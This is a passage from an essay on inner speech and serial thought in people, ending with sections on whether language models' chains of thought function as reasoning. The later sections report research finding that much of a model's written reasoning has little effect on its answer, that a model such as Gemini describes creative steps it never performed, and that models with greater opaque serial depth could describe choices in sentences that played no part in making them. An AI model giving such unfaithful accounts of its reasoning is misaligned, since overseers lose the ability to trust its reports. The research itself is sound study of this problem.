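Fedorenko and colleagues accept that people who grow up without language often have difficulties, but say that these people can still learn mathematics and reason about causes. Chelsea's results mainly support the claim that language helps people learn to reason. They don't show that adults who learned with the help of language still reason in sentences.

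### Losing silent speech but keeping some language

Langland-Hassan, Faries and colleagues (2015) tested silent speech more directly in *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia*. They showed 40 pairs of pictures to 11 people with aphasia and 12 healthy people, who had to judge silently whether the names rhymed. The healthy people averaged 36.4 correct answers, and those with aphasia averaged 21.6, barely better than guessing. Yet the people with aphasia got more than 85 per cent right when an experimenter said the words aloud, and several were good at naming pictured objects aloud.

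The study provides hardly any evidence for or against the idea that planning depends on inner speech. Six of the 11 people scored below the normal range for executive function, the ability to plan and control what one is doing. But those who did worse at silent rhymes did, if anything, slightly better at executive function (the correlation was −0.29), though with so few people this could easily be chance. Nearly everyone was also guessing at the rhymes, so there was little real variation in silent rhyming to compare with anything else.

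One patient's results are still suggestive. A woman of 59 got 17 of the 40 silent rhymes right, which is no better than chance, but nine of the ten spoken ones. Her executive function score was 37 out of 40, the highest in the group. If she really couldn't talk to herself silently, she could still plan and control her actions very well. But Langland-Hassan and colleagues acknowledge that the silent task may have been hard for other reasons. People had to find two names, sometimes choosing between words like "package" and "box", and remember both while comparing them, so someone with inner speech might still fail.

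Aphasia doesn't always stop inner speech. In *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, Alexander, Hedrick and Stark (2024) prompted 23 people with aphasia 30 times over three weeks, and they reported inner speech more than 78 per cent of the time. This figure is probably too high, for the same reasons that other untrained reports are, and none of the 23 had severe aphasia. But Alexander and colleagues found no sign that people with worse aphasia reported less inner speech.

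### Why aphasia and anendophasia test different things

People with anendophasia feel no inner speech, but they can still speak, read and write normally. If someone with anendophasia reasons well, this shows that people can reason without feeling inner speech, but their working language system might be doing the reasoning without their feeling it. Aphasia damages the ability to use language, and may or may not impair inner speech. Unfelt language is a much less plausible explanation for good reasoning in someone with severe aphasia, because their language system is badly damaged.

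Poor reasoning would be less informative in someone with aphasia than in Tomas, because the stroke may have damaged more than language. Good reasoning after a stroke doesn't show how healthy people reason either, because a person who has lost language may solve problems in a way they never needed before. Patients can therefore show that reasoning is possible without sentences, but finding out whether people like Tomas use sentences to reason would require scanning them.

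Patients with severe aphasia also can't easily say whether they were aware of the steps they took to solve a problem, so their successes are stronger evidence against the claim that reasoning needs language than against the claim that conscious reasoning does. People who recover can describe what their thinking was like. *‘What the…!’* mentions people with temporary aphasia who reported that they had still had conscious thoughts. Jill Bolte Taylor, a neuroanatomist who had a stroke, remembered a "dramatic silence" in her head and found it harder to reason, but she also remembered thinking in pictures. These memories may be inaccurate, because they come from a time when the person's brain was not working normally, but they suggest that conscious thought can continue when language is largely gone, though reasoning may get harder.

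## Whether thought can be serial without words

In Dennett's account of the Joycean machine, conscious thought proceeds one step at a time, and language makes it do so. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. Tomas, the invented traveller with no inner speech, seems to have ruled out the direct train before he considered the other one, and people with severe aphasia who can still plan presumably think one step at a time too. If so, something other than words may be keeping their thoughts in order.

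### Decisions that wait their turn

When people have to respond to two signals in quick succession, the second response comes late, and the delay is longer the closer together the signals are. Psychologists call this the psychological refractory period. It occurs even when the two tasks are unrelated and use different senses and different parts of the body.

Sigman and Dehaene (2005), in *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, had people judge whether a tone was high or low and whether a number on a screen was larger or smaller than 45. Some people got the tone first and others the number, with a gap of up to about a second. The second response was delayed when the gap was 350 milliseconds or less, but the delay was gone at gaps of 600 milliseconds or more.

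Their explanation divides each task into perceiving the signal, deciding, and making the response. People can perceive one signal while deciding about another, but they can make only one decision at a time. If *P* is the time it takes to perceive a signal and *D* the time it takes to decide, then

wait before the second decision = (*P*₁ + *D*₁) − (gap + *P*₂)

and there is no wait if the result is negative. Suppose, for illustration, that perceiving takes 100 milliseconds and deciding 500 in both tasks. If the number appears 100 milliseconds after the tone, the person has perceived it by 200 milliseconds but is busy with the tone until 600, so the number waits for 400. With a gap of 500 milliseconds or more, it doesn't wait at all. For the simplest version of the real number task, Sigman and Dehaene estimate that deciding took about 550 milliseconds, while perceiving and responding together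 took only 180.

Two of the results suggest that the wait was not caused by people silently saying "high" or "larger" as they decided, though they may have done so. Spelling the number out as a word normally slowed people by about 70 milliseconds, but not when the number came soon after the tone, because people could read the word while they waited to decide. So reading a word doesn't need the stage that causes the delay. Deciding also took longer for numbers close to 45, whereas silently saying "larger" should take as long for 46 as for 90. This evidence is indirect. A better test would be to give both tasks to people who report no inner speech, who should show little or no delay if silent words cause it.

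Researchers disagree about why people make decisions one at a time. *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance* describes this bottleneck as "virtually invincible", while *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* sets out a dispute over whether it is built into the brain or people choose to take tasks one at a time. In *Simultaneous cognitive operations in working memory after dual-task practice*, six students practised keeping track of a changing number and a changing position in space. After 24 sessions, doing both updates together took no longer than doing the slower one alone. That fits Dennett's view that natural selection did not wire a serial processor into the brain. If doing tasks one at a time is partly a strategy, people might learn it from their culture, but they wouldn't need words to follow it.

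### Adding two and comparing with five

In the refractory period, one decision waits for another but doesn't depend on it, since deciding about a tone doesn't help anyone decide about a number. Serial thought also requires each step to use the result of the one before. Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011), in *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, compared independent tasks with chained ones, in which people need the result of one task to do the other. Chaining added time beyond the ordinary delay and made response times more variable.

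In *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, Sackur and Dehaene (2009) studied a chain of two operations, which is about as short as a chain can be. People saw a digit, added or subtracted two, and then judged whether the result was larger or smaller than five. In four experiments, Sackur and Dehaene measured response times, cued people when to respond, primed them with other stimuli, and tested them with digits they didn't consciously see.

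People asked to add two to a number and then compare the result with five did the two operations roughly in order, but the comparison seemed to start before the addition had finished. Someone who sees a 4 should answer "larger", since six is more than five, but the comparison first uses the 4, which favours "smaller", and only later the 6. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people solve the problem by silently saying "four plus two is six, and six is more than five", because that sentence contains no comparison of four with five. A defender of that view could reply that the mistaken comparison happens in the background while the silent sentence produces the answer.

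People could also perform either operation alone on a digit they had not consciously seen, but they could chain the two only if they had consciously seen the digit. Sackur and Dehaene's results therefore support a link between serial and conscious thought, at least for this task, but provide no evidence either way about whether the steps were verbal.

Hand movements can also reveal the order of a person's mental steps. In *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues (2017) asked adults to point to the answers to simple sums on a number line. The finger set off towards the larger number in the sum and then veered towards the answer, which suggests that people dealt with the numbers one after the other. Researchers could use this method to study the order of Tomas's steps without asking him to describe them.

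### A serial machine built from parallel parts

In *The human Turing machine*, Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011) try to explain how a brain with a hundred billion neurons working at once can produce slow, orderly thought. They attribute it to competition between groups of neurons, whereas Dennett attributed it to culture and self-talk.

Their model uses "productions", rules that pair a condition with an action. Applied to the add-and-compare task, it would work roughly like this:

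1. A 4 appears. Some groups of neurons stay active to hold the digit and the instructions in memory.
2. They send signals to many other groups at once, each of which represents a different production. Activity in these groups builds up, and each group inhibits the others.
3. The group for "add two" reaches a threshold before its rivals and fires a burst that affects much of the brain.
4. The burst changes the contents of memory, which now holds a 6 and the instruction to compare.
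5. The new contents favour the production "compare with five", and another race begins.

Each round takes about 100 to 250 milliseconds. Thought is serial in this model because only one production wins each round, and its win changes the memory that the next round depends on. None of this requires words. The model also allows for the overlap that Sackur and Dehaene found, since one group can build up some activity while another is winning.

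Zylberberg and colleagues connect serial processing with what people can report in words. In a related effect called the attentional blink, people who are busy with one picture often fail to see a second if another image quickly replaces it, and so can't report it. But people who can put a step into words afterwards didn't necessarily use words to take it.

In 2011 the model was still mostly conceptual. *The Brain's Router* (Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues, 2010) had described a simulated network of neurons that reproduces the refractory period, but that network can't use the result of one step as the input to the next, as Chateau-Laurent (2020) points out in *Flexible serial processing in networks of spiking neurons*. *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations* (Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues, 2013) describes a network that does simplified arithmetic and solves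 puzzles about moving blocks. Chateau-Laurent's own model can perform many steps in a row, with response times that follow the same pattern as people's. These simulations show that a network of neurons could produce serial thought without language, but not that the brain does it this way.

Recordings from monkeys are better evidence that thought can be serial without words, because they show that animals without language can chain at least two operations. In an experiment that Zylberberg and colleagues describe, monkeys kept their eyes on one point while they mentally traced a curve from it to a red or green marker. They then had to find a disc of the same colour and look at it. They couldn't know which disc to look for until they had traced the curve, so the second operation depended on the first. Extra activity for the curve appeared in the monkeys' visual cortex about 192 milliseconds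 after the picture was shown, and extra activity for the disc appeared at about 435 milliseconds.

### What language might add

A defender of Dennett could accept all this and reply that language was never needed to explain how people do two-step tasks designed by an experimenter. Ines, the traveller who talks to herself all day, had no instructions to follow. She decided to work out when she would arrive, remembered that the direct train was no good while she considered the other one, and could have gone back to the direct train if six minutes had seemed too short for the change. Perhaps people need language to devise a sequence of steps like this, remember the results and return to them.

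Zylberberg and colleagues list as open questions how the brain learns sequences of productions and whether people have a special version of the machine that can run one sequence inside another. They speculate that the serial architecture is much more developed in people than in other primates. Language could account for part of that difference. An experimenter can explain the add-and-compare task to a person in one sentence, whereas a monkey presumably has to learn its task through many rewarded attempts. People can also give themselves such instructions.

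*A Cognitive Neural Architecture Able to Learn and Communicate through Natural Language* describes how a model could use words in this way to add two to each of the digits 6, 3, 9 and 4. The model puts the digits into a store for speech sounds, attends to the 6, retrieves the sentence "six plus two equals eight", and outputs "eight". It then puts the original digits back into the store and moves on to the 3. The words keep the list available while the model works on one digit. According to the paper, the model could retrieve the answer in other ways, so it doesn't need the sentence about six and two. It is harder to do without the list, but a person could also write it down.

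In *Symbols and mental programs*, Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues propose instead that human thought is special because people have several internal languages, for subjects such as mathematics, music and shapes, which rely on different brain circuits from ordinary language. Each combines a few symbols into programs, and one program can contain another. For example, someone might remember twelve tones as "two high, two low, three times" without using those words. *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* tests this idea with sequences made from two sounds. If the proposal is right, people can hold a long, structured sequence in mind without sentences, but remembering a tune is quite different from deciding what to work out next.

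To show that long sequences of thought need language, researchers would have to find that blocking inner speech impairs performance more as the sequence gets longer, and more when people choose the steps themselves. Blocking inner speech would also have to impair performance more than an equally demanding non-verbal task does. The interference experiments on task switching and long sums don't show all this. They suggest only that inner speech helps people keep their place, which they can also do in other ways.

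The task in *Reasoning with programs in replay* comes closer to what is needed. Participants learned to associate pictures, such as a newspaper or a spaceship, with operations, such as swapping the hat on a cartoon face. They then carried out new sequences of these operations mentally. But newspapers and hats are easy to name, so participants may have talked themselves through the sequence. If people who report no inner speech did the task equally well, they would probably not need to talk themselves through it, at least for sequences of that length.

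Deaf children with no access to a sign language could provide evidence about whether longer sequences of thought require language. If they could invent and follow plans as long as those of other children their age, language would not be necessary, though it might still be useful. Chelsea, who first learned language at 32 and had trouble putting pictures in order, is some evidence that it is necessary, but her lack of schooling may explain the difficulty.

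### What sampled experience adds

A 2006 lecture at the Collège de France attributes to Turing the assumption that people are aware of only one mental object at a time. Reports from Hurlburt's beeper method don't support this, since people sometimes describe more than one experience at the same beep. One of them, Dorothy, described wordless thoughts about both her feet and her dirty clothes.

Dorothy's thoughts about her laundry and her feet don't contradict the claim that reasoning is serial, because neither depended on the other. She could have both at once and still have to finish one step of a calculation before starting the next.

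People also report that an unsymbolized thought comes all at once, whereas a sentence takes time to say. Wordless thinking can still be serial, because the steps in reasoning are complete thoughts rather than individual words. When Ines says "six minutes to change", she does not infer "minutes" from "six". Her reasoning is serial because one complete thought leads to another, and a thought that arrives all at once can do that just as well.

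People also probably can't always tell what order their thoughts came in. According to Zylberberg and colleagues, people in refractory-period experiments don't notice that their second response was slow. If they can miss a delay of a few hundred milliseconds, Diane may have thought that she rarely ate breakfast, then inferred that the cereal might go to waste, and experienced the two thoughts as simultaneous.

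### Which part of Dennett's claim is at risk

Variation in inner speech could threaten the claim that language maintains serial thought in adults, if the claim is about language that people experience. Nedergaard and Lupyan's study doesn't test this, because it had no chained tasks. A better test would extend Sackur and Dehaene's task to five or six operations and compare people with and without inner speech, without letting them use paper or talk aloud. If both groups did equally well, that would suggest adults don't need inner speech to keep such a sequence in order. Dennett could accept that result more easily than someone who thinks adults' serial thought uses only sentences, since he allows that it can use images too.

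This kind of evidence does not refute the claim that language first made thought serial, since Tomas may have learned to think in steps by asking and answering questions aloud as a child, then kept the habit without the words. The monkeys are a bigger problem for Dennett because they never had words. If the refractory period turns out to be built into the brain, he would also have to accept that evolution produced some of the serial order he attributes to culture.

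He could concede that these short chains don't need words and still keep most of his argument. The hominid in his story was stuck on a problem and had to think of a useful question to ask, which neither a monkey tracing a curve nor a student adding two to four has to do.

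## Reading a language model's reasoning as inner speech

Words do make long sequences of steps possible in language models, and engineers can state exactly why. A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many recent models write out some working before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. Given the trains on Ines's departure board, a model might write that the direct one gets in at 10:50, that the walk makes it 11:05, which is too late, and that the 10:35 is worth checking. Ines, the traveller who talks to herself all day, said almost the same thing, so people easily read such a text as the model's inner monologue.

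### The comparison in print

Some language models write out their reasoning in text the user doesn't see. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) call these hidden texts inner monologues, "reminiscent of the introspective processes that humans report" when reflecting on their own thoughts and feelings. They cite Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013). But Hurlburt and his colleagues stress how much inner speaking varies, and hardly any of their everyday examples involve working something out.

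Liu and Wang (2026) go further in *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now*. They call inner speech a strategy "widely deployed by humans during thinking, planning, and reasoning", say it has "irreplaceable importance" in rational thought, and say that models such as DeepSeek-R1 explicitly simulate this use of language. They cite research in which blocking inner speech made people worse at planning and self-control. Other studies of verbal interference support them on some tasks, but "irreplaceable" is too strong, because a plus sign on the page or a few numbered tokens can replace much of what inner speech does.

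These comparisons rarely mention people without inner speech. A popular essay, *The Quiet Mind*, does, and suggests that language models may not "think in words" either, because they work in an internal format that only later becomes text. That may be right about the internal format, but the model also takes the text it has written back in as input, and this affects what it writes next.

A chain of thought is "inner" only in the sense that a company may hide it from users. Anyone with access to the system can read it, which makes it more like muttering or notes on paper than like silent speech. *Private speech* (Liang, Tay and Dennis, 2026) compares a language model with children, whose private speech is audible.

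Inner speech is an experience, so a chain of thought is literally inner speech only if the model experiences it. Mann and Gregory, in *Might text-davinci-003 Have Inner Speech?*, avoid the issue by defining inner speech as internal representations with linguistic structure that an agent generates and can access. Comșa and Shanahan separate how introspection feels from the processes that produce a report, and discuss only the processes. One can ask whether a chain of thought does the same job as inner speech without assuming that the model feels anything, but the answer would not settle whether the model has experiences.

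### What the written words do

Most current language models are transformers. To choose the next token, a transformer passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the results of the layer below. While it processes a later token, it can use what it calculated for earlier tokens, but only by carrying those results further up the stack. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only as a written token, which the program adds to the text before running the whole stack again.

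Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use this fact to explain why hard problems push a model's reasoning into its text. The longest possible sequence of steps in which each depends on the one before is

layer steps in sequence ≤ number of layers × number of tokens written

A model with 60 layers can take at most 60 sequential steps to produce one token. If it writes 500 tokens, it can take at most 60 × 500 = 30,000 sequential steps.

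The real figure is usually much lower, because most tokens don't carry a result forward. If the model wrote 500 full stops, each would go back in as input, but it would be the same whatever the model had just calculated, so it couldn't pass a result to the next step. The extra length helps only if what the model writes varies with what it has worked out, as "11:05" does.

A layer is also an imprecise unit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that one layer may include several operations and that researchers could reasonably count them differently. They propose counting the rounds of simple operations a calculation needs if all the operations that can run at the same time do so. For example, adding eight numbers takes three rounds, because four pairs are added first, then two pairs of subtotals, then the last two. By this count, the smallest of the four Google Gemma 3 models they analysed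 needs at most 4,490 rounds between one token and the next, and the largest needs at most 11,662.

Some calculations can't be shortened by doing parts of them at once. Theorists have shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems that need relatively few rounds of computation, one after another, unless it writes intermediate steps. If some widely believed conjectures are true, no calculation with so few rounds can solve certain problems that a step-by-step procedure solves in reasonable time. One is a general form of planning in which the results of each action depend partly on chance. Writing the steps down removes the limit because the model makes another pass through its layers for every new token.

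These theorems show that in a long enough problem, a model needs at least some of the text it writes to reach the answer. But they describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so we can't use them to work out how much a particular model must write to solve a particular problem. Ruling out the direct train, for example, takes one addition and one comparison, which 60 layers should easily be able to do without any written text.

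A language model that reasons in text resembles Dennett's Joycean machine, a serial process running on parallel hardware, more closely than anything yet found in a brain. Dennett imagines a hominid that hears its own question and answers it, and a transformer similarly takes each word it produces as input for the next. But the transformer's designers built it to work this way, so the resemblance is not evidence about what culture did to human brains.

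### One human style taken for all

Sampling studies find inner speech in only about a quarter of people's moments on average, with huge differences between individuals. Ines reasons mostly in words, but Tomas, the traveller with no inner speech, does not, if his account is right. The argument that a model reasons as people do because both use words therefore relies on a premise that is true of only some people, some of the time.

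Mann and Gregory's test shows how easy the assumption is to make. They gave text-davinci-003, a model related to the one behind the first version of ChatGPT, tasks that they thought a person would do with inner speech. In one, they asked for only the last word of its full answer, where they say a person would "presumably" produce the rest silently. Asked for the last word of the second line of "Jingle Bells", the model answered "Bells", though the line ends with "sleigh". It correctly answered that "dog" rhymes with "log", but denied that "shorten" rhymes with "lorten", giving as its reason that one vowel was "o" and the other was "o".

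They concluded that the evidence was mixed at best, and they had thought from the start that a chatbot was extremely unlikely to have inner speech. Better answers from the chatbot wouldn't have strengthened the evidence much, because Nedergaard and Lupyan found that people with little inner speech also get most rhymes right. A correct rhyme is therefore weak evidence that a person has been talking silently, and even weaker evidence that a program has, since the program has processed a vast amount of verse.

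Even if everyone were like Ines, similar sentences wouldn't show that similar processes produced them. Ines can keep her place on her fingers, or stop talking to herself and look at the board. A standard transformer has only its text to rely on when it needs a long sequence of dependent steps. She and the model might produce identical words but rely on them to different degrees.

Researchers can compare people with models without assuming anything about inner speech. MIT's *The cost of thinking* describes a study in which de Varda gave the same problems to human volunteers and reasoning models, then compared the people's response times with the number of tokens the models produced. A match would suggest that the same problems are demanding for both, whether or not the volunteers used inner speech to solve them, because response time is measured the same way in either case.

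### Whether the text is idle

The opposite mistake is to argue that if Tomas can reason without feeling any words, perhaps reasoning doesn't need words, and the model's chain of thought is only commentary on reasoning done elsewhere.

This doesn't follow, because Tomas can carry the result of one step into the next in other ways. Activity in a brain can circulate, so what he has just worked out can affect earlier stages of processing without his saying it. A standard transformer can't do this within a single pass. Whether its text affects its answer depends on how the model is built and what it has learned, and researchers can test this by changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes.

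In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested three models on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They cut off the chain of thought after each sentence and made the model answer at once. Usually the model's confidence in its eventual answer jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, and then stayed high. On average, this happened after 13 to 23 per cent of the chain of thought for Google's gemma-4-26B, depending on the task, and after 43 to 68 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

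They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's working on competition mathematics problems.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged: altered before the boundary | Answer unchanged: altered after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text often affected the answer, but much of the later text did not, even though it contained plenty of hedging and rechecking. Someone reading the later text as a monologue would think the model was still in doubt, although stopping the model before that text would have produced the same answer.

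Scalena and colleagues call the later steps "epiphenomenal", meaning that they have little or no effect on the answer. This is somewhat overstated, since altering half the later numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers. The comparison is also uneven. When they altered the later text, the model still had the original earlier text, but when they altered the earlier text, they removed everything after it, so the model had no chance to detect the mistake. They also kept only cases where the working had improved the answer, so the results describe what the text does in those cases and don't measure how often it helps.

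In a small study, *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave two small models puzzles that required two to six lookups in a list of facts about made-up names. They ran each puzzle again with one fact changed, recorded the model's internal activity where it wrote the changed step, and copied that activity into the original run. In the larger model, this switched the answer to the one they had predicted in 76.9 per cent of cases, compared with about 11 per cent when they copied the activity to a random place. In the smaller model, it did so in 54.8 per cent of cases overall, falling from 68 per cent on two-step puzzles to 30 per cent on six-step ones.

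Both models wrote their steps in the same format, and the analysis included only runs in which they reached the right answer, so a reader couldn't have told from the text that one model's steps contributed less. Artificial lookups differ greatly from ordinary reasoning, and two models are too few to establish a trend, but the results are enough to show that no single answer to whether written steps matter holds for every model.

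A sentence that seems to contribute nothing may also be a backup for information found elsewhere in the reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that removing or altering one step usually makes no meaningful difference, probably because the model can recover the answer from the others. Similarly, someone who has written "11:05" on both her hand and an envelope could lose the envelope and still be on time, but that wouldn't show that writing the time down was pointless.

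### What human text leaves out

Another argument for reading the text as thought is that models learn from what people write, so their written reasoning should resemble human thinking. This argument has some merit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that training on human text teaches a model to predict what people would write, so the words in its chain of thought should mean roughly what they mean to us. That is a good reason to expect a phrase like "too late" to have its ordinary meaning there.

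But human text records only what people put into words. Tomas described a wordless decision in sentences, and a model trained on his account would have no record of how making that decision felt. Worked solutions in textbooks leave out most of the false starts. Even Ines's silent sentences reach a training set only if she writes them down, and by then she has probably tidied them up.

Comșa and Shanahan give a clear example of a model describing a process it did not carry out. They asked Gemini, Google's model, for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description included picturing elephants on the savanna, jotting down phrases, and reading the poem aloud several times, although Gemini had no means of reading anything aloud. They conclude that the description most probably imitates what human writers say about their work.

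Another of their examples is harder to dismiss. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and the model has no direct access to it. They asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described this as plain and factual, and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding for love and answered "high". They count these correct answers as minimal introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn led to the answer, though other attempts failed.

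The model bases its judgment on evidence that anyone could use. Carruthers thinks people know their own unspoken thoughts in a very similar way, but by his 1998 standard, a thought known this way isn't conscious.

Later training can also change the text. Developers reward models for correct answers, which favors text that helps produce them, whether or not a person would have written it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this training has so far shaped chains of thought less than the original training on human text, but that much more of it could make them harder to understand.

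### What the three views imply for models

The verbal view is a claim about conscious human reasoning, so no result about a language model can confirm or refute it. But Carruthers's test, that a sentence is the thought itself only if it directly causes the next step, applies quite well to models. Ines can't settle this by introspection, but researchers can replace a sentence in a model's reasoning and leave the rest unchanged. Judging by Scalena and colleagues' results, sentences before the commitment boundary often pass a rough version of the test, and many later ones fail. A model can therefore, in a functional sense, do some of its reasoning in its text, even if not all of the text is part of that reasoning.

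The wordless view also concerns conscious thought. In a language model, the functional counterpart of a wordless conscious thought would be a step that affects the answer but never appears in the text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for such steps in Claude, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they identified an internal pattern that tends to make the model write that word, now or later. They gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" became active, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The same kind of swap worked in 54 to 70 per cent of trials on 50 two-step questions, depending on the version of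 Claude.

They also gave one version the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and asked for only the answer. The patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order through the model's successive layers. This is serial processing without written words, although it all has to fit within a single pass.

These steps were closer to words than Abigail's thought about Julio's truck was. Gurnee and colleagues describe the patterns as "unspoken words", and their method finds only concepts that have a word in the model's vocabulary. The patterns made up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity by one measure, and much of its processing went on without them. For example, when the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model would name a French author but still continue the passage in fluent Spanish.

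Condensed inner speech, in which "late" stands for a whole sentence, might be a closer human comparison, but this too is only a comparison of function. Gurnee and colleagues say that the patterns share several features of access consciousness, meaning that the model can report them and use them in reasoning. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. Dehaene, whose experiments on two-step arithmetic bear on serial thought in people, and Lionel Naccache have written a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). The model's descriptions of its own mental life can't answer that question alone, because a model can produce such descriptions by imitation, as Gemini did with its poem.

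The tool view fits the mechanism best. Once a language model has written "11:05", it can use that result in its next pass, much as Ines could if she wrote it on her hand. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner applies the idea on a larger scale. He proposes using a whole language model as the inner speech of a bigger system, with separate parts for functions such as memory and imagination. He draws on Vygotsky's account of private speech, which can help a child remember the order of movements in tying her shoes. The language model would guide the rest of the system without doing all of its reasoning.

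But on the tool view, people can replace inner speech, whereas a standard transformer has no replacement for text when a problem needs more sequential steps than its layers allow, though designers could provide one. A recurrent network passes an internal state from each token to the next. With 60 layers and 500 tokens, that allows roughly 60 + 500 = 560 sequential steps that don't go through the text. Other designs feed the top layer's result back into the bottom layer as numbers, without turning it into a word. Repeating this 500 times would allow the full 60 × 500 = 30,000 steps without writing any text.

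Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that the number of steps available between written tokens has grown only slowly in models whose details are public. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the figure for the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They also warn that designs with internal feedback could increase it enormously. Their measure depends on how a model is built and trained, and doesn't change if further training makes the model's text hard to follow. A low figure therefore limits how much the model can work out between tokens, but doesn't guarantee that the text accurately describes the model's reasoning. A model with a high figure could choose between Ines's trains without writing anything and, if asked, might then describe the choice in sentences that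 had played no part in making it.
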